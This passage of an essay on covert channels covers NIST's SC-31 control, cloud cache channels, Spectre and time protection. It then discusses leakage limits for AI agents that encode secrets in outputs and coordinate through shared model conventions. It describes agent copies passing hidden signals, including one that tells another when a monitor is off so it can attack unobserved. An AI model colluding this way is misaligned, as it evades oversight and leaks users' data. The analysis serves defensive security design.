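The standard still has an optional requirement to limit "illicit information flows" to a maximum capacity, but it doesn't recommend a number. Whoever writes the product's security requirements has to fill it in, so a buyer can demand 1 bit per second or any other limit.

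### The control that almost nobody has to apply

The old procedure survives most clearly in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Control SC-31, "Covert Channel Analysis", has a basic part and three optional enhancements:

| Part of SC-31 | What the organization has to do |
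| --- | --- |
| Basic control | Identify possible covert storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth |
| Enhancement 1 | Test some of the channels to find out which are exploitable |
| Enhancement 2 | Reduce the maximum bandwidth to values that the organization chooses |
| Enhancement 3 | Measure some of the channels where the system actually operates |

This is close to what Gligor recommended in 1993, including having people who know the setting choose the limits. NIST warns that bandwidth in a laboratory may differ a lot from bandwidth in use. It also says that eliminating covert channels completely, especially timing channels, usually reduces performance too much.

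Federal agencies normally start from one of three baseline sets of controls, depending on whether a security failure in the system would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* leaves SC-31 and its enhancements out of all three, and out of the privacy baseline. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the baselines for industrial control systems omit it too. A federal system's impact level alone therefore doesn't require SC-31, although an agency can add the control when it adapts a baseline to its own risks.

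CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) sets out a separate process for national security systems, so a classified system may have to meet SC-31 even though the ordinary baselines omit it.

NIST also omits from the baselines its controls for preventing exfiltration and for analyzing traffic to find covert exfiltration, so agencies decide whether to use them, as they do with covert channels. The moderate and high baselines do include SC-4, which covers information left in shared resources but explicitly excludes covert channels.

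When NIST updated the catalog in August 2025, it did not list SC-31 among the changed controls. The existing text still fits some AI agents well. NIST considers covert channel analysis meaningful where information might flow between security domains without authorization, such as in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. The payment agent, with its customer records and public repository, is in a similar position. An operator could apply SC-31 to it as written, but would have to set the limit.

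### Why the rates rose

The inode table channel in Secure Xenix lost time on every bit because the sender and receiver had to take turns on one processor. On a modern processor, the sender and receiver can run at the same time on different cores, so they don't have to wait for the processor to switch between them. They can also signal through a cache, which responds in billionths of a second. If setting and reading a bit took one microsecond each, such a channel could carry 500,000 bits per second.

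Delays in the operating system don't help much against channels that use the cache or the memory bus, because a program can use either without making a system call. Millen describes a system with an adjustable delay on every system call, which could slow a channel to any rate the administrator liked. He already knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were "nearly unavoidable".

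Cloud computing made these channels a commercial concern, because virtual machines that belong to different customers may share a processor. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues published an early measurement in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). Later studies include *Whispers in the Hyper-space* by Wu, Xu and Wang (2012), *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* by Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015), and *Hello from the Other Side* by Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017). All four report rates between cooperating virtual machines:

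| Study | Shared hardware | Setting | Bits per second | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Cache | Amazon's cloud | 0.2 | 11 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | Amazon's cloud | Over 100 | About a second |
| Liu and colleagues | Cache | Laboratory | Up to 1.2 million | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Maurice and colleagues | Cache | Amazon's cloud | Over 360,000 | 0.4 milliseconds |

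The 2009 rate of 0.2 bits per second was well under the Orange Book's 1 bit per second. By 2017, the best published rate in the same company's cloud was 1.8 million times higher. The increase came mainly from researchers finding better ways to use the cache and correct errors, since processors did not become a million times faster in those eight years. An operator who declared the channel acceptable based on the 2009 measurement would have underestimated its capacity.

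These rates apply only if both virtual machines are on the same physical computer. A customer can rule that out by renting a whole machine, which costs more but requires no estimate of bandwidth.

### What Spectre and Meltdown changed

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks on processors from several manufacturers. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. An attacker can arrange for that work to involve a secret and then infer the secret from how long later memory accesses take.

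In a Spectre attack, the discarded instructions act as the sender on a cache channel. Gligor assumed that the sender was a Trojan horse, so an administrator who trusted every program with access to a secret could consider covert channels a minor risk. With Spectre, the sender can be the victim's own code, even if that code is not malicious and has no conventional bugs. Fast cache channels therefore became a danger even to people who had no malicious software with access to their secrets.

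Meltdown could read the operating system's memory at around 4 million bits per second. At that speed, nobody proposed slowing the leak to an acceptable rate. Operating system developers hid most of the system's own memory from ordinary programs, and browser makers moved websites into separate processes. Browser makers also made their clocks less precise, much as fuzzy time had done on the VAX, and temporarily disabled a form of shared memory that web pages could use to build their own clocks.

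### Time protection

The research that most directly continues the old work tries to close timing channels by separating programs. Hypervisors, as virtual machine monitors are now usually called, had become popular for security again by the time Karger wrote *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, which contrasts the new designs with Digital's kernel. Ordinary hypervisors separate memory but let programs share caches and other hidden parts of the processor.

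In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argue that operating systems should prevent interference through timing as routinely as they protect memory. They built a version of the seL4 kernel that divides programs into security domains and does five things:

- It gives each domain its own part of the larger caches, through cache coloring.
- It clears the small caches and other state inside a core whenever the core switches to another domain.
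- It makes every switch take the same time, because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data.
- It gives each domain a separate copy of the kernel, so that domains can't signal through the kernel's own use of the cache.
- It holds back interrupts from a domain's devices until that domain's turn.

Ge and colleagues tested the design on Intel and Arm processors by running a sender and a receiver and estimating how much information got through. For most channels, leakage fell to a level the researchers could not distinguish from noise. The main exception was a cache on the Intel processor, where leakage fell from more than 2 bits per observation to a few hundredths of a bit. They traced the remaining leakage to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program asks for it, which the kernel could not fully reset. The average slowdown was a few percent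 at most.

A few hundredths of a bit per observation adds up if the receiver can make many observations. At 100 domain switches per second, a leak of 0.05 bits per switch would come to 5 bits per second, which is above the old limit. The design also can't stop domains running at the same time on different cores from competing for the path to memory, so the kernel has to run one domain at a time across all the cores, like the scheduler Gligor described.

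Later work moved part of the defense into hardware. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added an instruction to an open-source processor that clears all the hidden state in a core and always takes the same time. Using the instruction slowed programs by about 2 percent. Data center processors are much more complex, so the slowdown on them could be larger.

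Formal analysis has also advanced since Cock, Ge and colleagues considered timing channels beyond its reach. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues give a mathematical description of time protection that connects to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels. Such a proof is difficult to apply to a real processor because manufacturers rarely document hidden state completely.

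Time protection could separate agents that an operator runs on its own machines. It addresses the general problem behind OpenAI's 2026 tests, in which agents passed data through shared hardware, but it has no effect on what an agent writes in a report.

### Too expensive, or sold to the wrong buyers?

One reading of this history is that the limits failed because meeting them took too much time and money. The short list of products supports this reading, as do the cancellation of the VAX kernel and the absence of SC-31 from every ordinary baseline. Buyers wanted cheap general-purpose computers that ran the latest software, but a thorough evaluation could take years, and a product's hardware was often out of date by the time it was certified.

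But weak demand may also mean that buyers saw little danger. Covert channels are hard to use, since a Trojan horse has to find the data, encode it and send it slowly to a receiver without being detected. Millen recalls that for years nobody answered the question of whether anyone had really done this. Then Bob Morris, a former chief scientist at the National Security Agency's computer security center, answered it at a workshop with only the word "Yes". Morris was in a position to know, but he did not say how common the attacks were or how much they leaked.

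The practice can also be seen as a success where buyers accepted restricted systems. The XTS line survived for decades, largely in guards, which are computers that pass a narrow range of approved messages between networks of different classifications. Its later model, the XTS-400, received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL5 in 2005, when that level still required covert channel analysis. NIST still recommends the analysis for such systems. A guard has one job and runs few programs, so its developers can list most of the channels, and its users don't expect it to run general-purpose software such as a web browser.

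The second reading fits the evidence better, though these buyers mostly paid for separation. The bandwidth limit applied to the leakage that remained after the designers removed most of the sharing. There is little sign that a numerical limit ever made a busy, general-purpose shared computer safe for secrets.

Most agents resemble the general-purpose computer more than the guard, because customers buy them for their range of tools. Operators are therefore more likely to accept a strict limit for a few narrow jobs, such as running inference next to a model's weights, than for an office assistant with email and a browser.

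## Whether a limit on bits is a limit on harm

An operator that accepts a strict limit on bits presumably wants to keep the harm from a leak small. Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak need not mean small harm. He distinguishes a guarantee about information, which limits the bits a service's owner can recover, from a guarantee about harm, which limits the worst damage to the customer. The guarantee about information implies the guarantee about harm only under extra assumptions about the sender.

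### From one bit to the worst outcome

The argument has four premises, which fit Lampson's example of the bill:

1. Some capacity remains, because the customer can check only that the bill looks plausible.
2. The service and its owner share background knowledge, so some choices stand out to both of them without any discussion. Game theorists call these Schelling points. A famous landmark is one for two people who have to meet in a strange city.
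3. A damaging fact can be short. Whether the customer is likely to default on a loan takes one bit, even if the file behind it takes millions.
4. The sender is strategic, meaning that it reasons about consequences. It will send the most damaging fact instead of an arbitrary piece of the file.

If both sides already know which question matters most, the bill only has to carry the answer. A limit of one bit per bill would then allow the worst leak on the first bill.

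Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would justify inferring little harm from few bits: the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared background to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available. He accepts that ordinary capacity reduction often meets the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits, but he thinks that meeting it for a short fact amounts to removing the channel.

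The third condition is also weaker than it looks. A yes-or-no fact at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, so a channel with a capacity of half a bit would satisfy the condition, yet a receiver could still guess the fact correctly 89 percent of the time. The diagnosis of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, and the capacity would have to stay below that for as long as the diagnosis matters. An operator would do better to limit the receiver's chance of guessing correctly.

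The first premise holds for most useful agents. Even Metere's monitor, at its strictest settings, lets an agent signal by choosing whether to send a message. The main exception is an agent that never had access to the secret or anything related to it.

### What the older designers assumed

The fourth premise is less new than the note suggests. Gligor assumed a Trojan horse, whose author could write it to look for the most valuable data. Schroeder de Witt's claim that a conventional program has no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of the record is true of a program that leaks by accident, but not of a Trojan horse written this way.

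Gligor's examples of session keys and satellite images also made the limit depend on the content, as did Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion. The criticism applies better to the Orange Book's general figures, because they were the same for every system.

The author of a Trojan horse had to decide in advance what it should look for, but an agent can decide after it sees the data. It can read a file that nobody had seen when the model was trained and work out which fact in it would do the most damage. It can also infer facts that the file doesn't state, such as a diagnosis from a series of payments to a clinic. This makes Gligor's threat analysis harder to carry out, because an operator can list its keys and records but not every conclusion that an agent might draw from them.

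One could object that this is just data compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt partly agrees, since classical confinement already allowed for any code. But he is concerned that a strategic sender chooses which information to keep based on the damage it will do.

### Agreement without prior contact

The older analyses assumed that the sender and receiver had agreed on a scheme in private. Copies of one model may not need such an agreement, because they tend to make the same choices.

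Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, two copies of the same model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, also found that copies of one model share default choices and that groups of mixed models make matching choices less often.

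The evidence is more mixed when the other party is human or culture matters. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested models on coordination questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose whatever was in the middle. More reasoning didn't help, but a prompt that asked for the most culturally relevant option brought the models level with people or above them.

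These experiments make the second premise plausible, but they don't test it directly. Ballestero et al. and Aharon et al. told the models to match each other and gave both sides the same explicit question. Tan et al. gave no such instruction, but their copies all took the same quiz and could write the answers openly on a shared wiki. To leak a fact in one hidden bit without prior contact, two agents would have to agree on which fact to send, which output carries it, and whether a 1 means yes.

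A sender and receiver who agree imperfectly on the question and code could still do a lot of damage. Suppose the receiver has the right question and code 72 percent of the time and otherwise reads a bit unrelated to the truth. If yes and no are equally likely answers, the receiver would be right 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 86 percent of the time.

A shared convention saves the sender the bits needed to identify the question it is answering. Identifying one of 1,000 possible questions takes about 10 bits. That saving is large compared with a limit of 1 bit, but small compared with the 1,000 bits that 50 corrections could hide in the payment example. A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, enough to state both the question and the answer, so the sender and receiver no longer need to guess the question. They still need a way to hide and find the text.

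For the same reason, the second condition offers operators little help. Ballestero and colleagues found that using different models for the two roles reduces agreement, as does raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. But a sender with a few bits to spare could make up for this by naming the question. Schroeder de Witt suggests that operators may have to govern what agents know in common, but says it is unclear how. Operators also can't easily test for such conventions by posing as one of the agents, because agents that authenticate their messages would recognize the impostor.

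### Why an average can mislead

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. It grew out of the need to tolerate small leaks. A password checker, for example, has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possibility. The usual measure was mutual information, the average reduction, in bits, of the receiver's uncertainty about the secret.

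Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that this average can rank two leaks in the wrong order. His example works for secrets of many lengths, including a random 128-bit key:

| Program | Average leak | Chance of guessing the whole key in one try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs the whole key if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise outputs 1 | 16.2 bits | At least 1 in 8 |
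| Always outputs the last 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |

The second program leaks slightly more information on average, but it leaves the key practically impossible to guess, whereas the first reveals the entire key one time in eight. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averages suit channels used many times, but not cases where a receiver sees only one or a few outputs.

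Smith proposed measuring the threat directly, by the chance that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the program's output raises that chance. On this measure the first program leaks about 125 bits and the second 17, which correctly ranks the first as the greater threat.

Capacity also ranks these two programs correctly, because it is calculated for the inputs that carry the most information. However, it averages over a channel's noise. Suppose a faulty gateway reveals the whole 128-bit key in one session out of 100 and nothing in the others. Its capacity is 1.28 bits per session, so it would pass a limit of 2 bits per session, although every session carries a 1 percent risk of revealing the key.

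### Gain functions and the factor of 2ᵇ

An adversary can benefit from a leak without guessing the whole secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) therefore lets the analyst specify the adversary's goal as a gain function g(w, x), which gives the adversary's gain from action w when the secret is x. The function can reward a close guess, a guess at one part or property of the secret, or success within a set number of tries.

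Let p(x) be the probability of secret x before the leak. Without any leak, the adversary picks the action with the highest expected gain:

G₀ = max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)

After the leak, the adversary can pick a different action for each observation y:

G₁ = Σ over y of [max over w of Σₓ p(x) P(y|x) g(w, x)]

The theorem says that

G₁ ≤ 2ᵇ × G₀

where b is the channel's min-capacity. To find it, the analyst takes the highest probability of each observation under any secret, adds these up, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* notes that the result has the nickname "miracle" theorem, presumably because it holds for every gain function and every p(x).

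The proof first replaces P(y|x), for each observation y, with its highest value under any secret x. This can only raise the sum, as long as no gain is negative. Each observation's term is then that highest value times the expected gain of an action chosen without the leak, which is at most G₀. Adding the terms gives a bound of 2ᵇ × G₀.

The operator has to use the right b. If the receiver can observe at most K different things, b is at most log₂ K, so a limit found by counting them is safe to use. For example, a message chosen from the 17 fixed strings in Pandey and colleagues' experiment can multiply the expected gain by at most 17. Using an average for b can make the limit too low. In the free-text version of that experiment, a sender that checked one draft leaked an estimated 0.18 bits on average. With b = 0.18, the formula would give a maximum accuracy of 57 percent, but the receiver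 was right 74.4 percent of the time. Limits that rely on noise would therefore need a separate calculation.

### One bit and three secrets

Suppose the receiver gets one reliable bit, so that b = 1 and the expected gain can at most double:

| What the receiver wants | Chance of success before | Chance after one bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient's diagnosis, at even odds between yes and no | 1/2 | 1 |
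| A 128-bit key, in one guess | 1/2¹²⁸ | 1/2¹²⁷ |
| The hour that another agent has picked at random from 24 | 1/24 | 1/12 |

The chance of a correct guess doubles in all three cases. The patient loses all privacy about the diagnosis, while the key is practically as safe as before. In the third case, the receiver learns from the bit which half of the day to consider, but its guess will still usually be wrong.

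The theorem limits how much a leak can multiply the expected gain, which is compatible with the objection that the result may still be the worst possible outcome. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 users who each have a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. The chance of success rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ for an adversary who needs all the passwords, and from 1 in 1,024 to certainty for one who needs any single password, although the leak is 10 bits in both cases.

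Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this literature but objects that its analysts fix in advance what the adversary values, whereas agents can choose for themselves. The theorem still holds in that case because it covers every gain function, including one that an agent thinks of after reading the data. Alvim and colleagues also prove that processing a secret before it enters a channel can't raise the channel's capacity, so the theorem covers any strategy for encoding the data. The sender's freedom matters because the sender can pick the question for which doubling the receiver's chances of answering correctly does the most harm.

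An operator can turn the theorem around to find a budget. If the adversary's chance of success starts at p₀ and must stay below p, it is enough to keep

b < log₂(p / p₀)

A thief who can test 2⁶⁰ keys has a 1 in 2⁶⁸ chance of finding a 128-bit key before any leak. To keep that chance below about one in a billion, the channel can leak at most 38 bits in total. If a diagnosis is equally likely to be positive or negative, keeping the receiver below 60 percent accuracy allows a total leak of only about a quarter of a bit over the whole time the diagnosis matters.

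### Where the factor gives no protection

The theorem requires that no gain is negative, so it does not cover an adversary who loses something by acting at the wrong time. Suppose an agent gains 1 by attacking while a monitor is off and loses 1 by attacking while it is on. The monitor is off one day in 100, so without information the agent does best to wait, and its expected gain is zero. If another copy sends it one bit a day indicating whether the monitor is off, it can attack only when the monitor is off, and its expected gain rises to 0.01 per day. A bound that is a multiple of the gain without information would still be zero, so it fails here. This exception matters because much of security depends on this kind of deterrence.

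A different limit, which follows from the results of Alvim and colleagues, still applies. An observation with K possible values can raise the expected gain by at most 1 − 1/K of the stakes. The stakes are the largest difference between the best and worst outcomes of any one action. A yes-or-no signal, which is one bit, can therefore be worth up to half the stakes, or $5 million if the stakes are $10 million.

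The theorem also limits an average over all possible secrets, so it guarantees little for a person whose secret is rare. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a receiver who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.9 percent of the time, and a leaked diagnosis barely improves that figure. But when a patient does have the disease, the leak raises the receiver's estimate of that from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. An operator who wants to protect each patient has to consider the worst case as well as the average.

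Finally, the theorem's baseline is what the adversary could achieve without the channel, which can be a lot when agents share conventions. If two copies of a model each independently pick midnight three times in four, they will both pick it 56 percent of the time without exchanging any bits, so limiting communication has no effect on how often this happens.

### Limiting what the receiver can do

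A bit limit works well when the harm depends on a large amount of information, as the earlier calculation for model weights illustrated. When one bit can decide the outcome, the operator has to reduce the stakes or the number of attempts instead:

| Possible harm | Does a bit limit bound it? | What else the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights | Yes, if the limit covers all servers and the whole period | Detect and stop the theft |
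| Loss of a long key | Yes, if the total leak stays well below the key's length | Replace the key often |
| Loss of a short password | Only with a very small budget | Lock the account after a few wrong guesses |
| A signal that tells another agent to act | No | Restrict that agent's permissions |
| Disclosure of a yes-or-no fact to an outsider | No, unless the total is a small fraction of a bit | Keep the fact away from the agent |

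Limiting guesses can protect even a four-digit PIN. If the PIN is random and a thief gets three tries, the chance of guessing it is 3 in 10,000. A leak of 5 bits multiplies that chance by at most 32, to just under 1 percent. Without the limit, the thief could try all 10,000 combinations and wouldn't need a leak.

Permissions do the same for signals between agents. If the receiving agent can make only one payment of $100 a day without human approval, no signal, however many bits it contains, can cause the agent to pay out more than that. The operator would have to set similar limits on everything else the agent can do, and count all the copies that might receive the signal. Schroeder de Witt also considers watching for the effects of a leak, but points out that this helps only if the effects become visible in time to prevent the harm.

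None of this works against outsiders, because an operator can't control what a blackmailer does with a diagnosis. The operator must keep the agent from learning the diagnosis, which means withholding related data too. Prescriptions or payments to a clinic may reveal it as reliably as the medical record.
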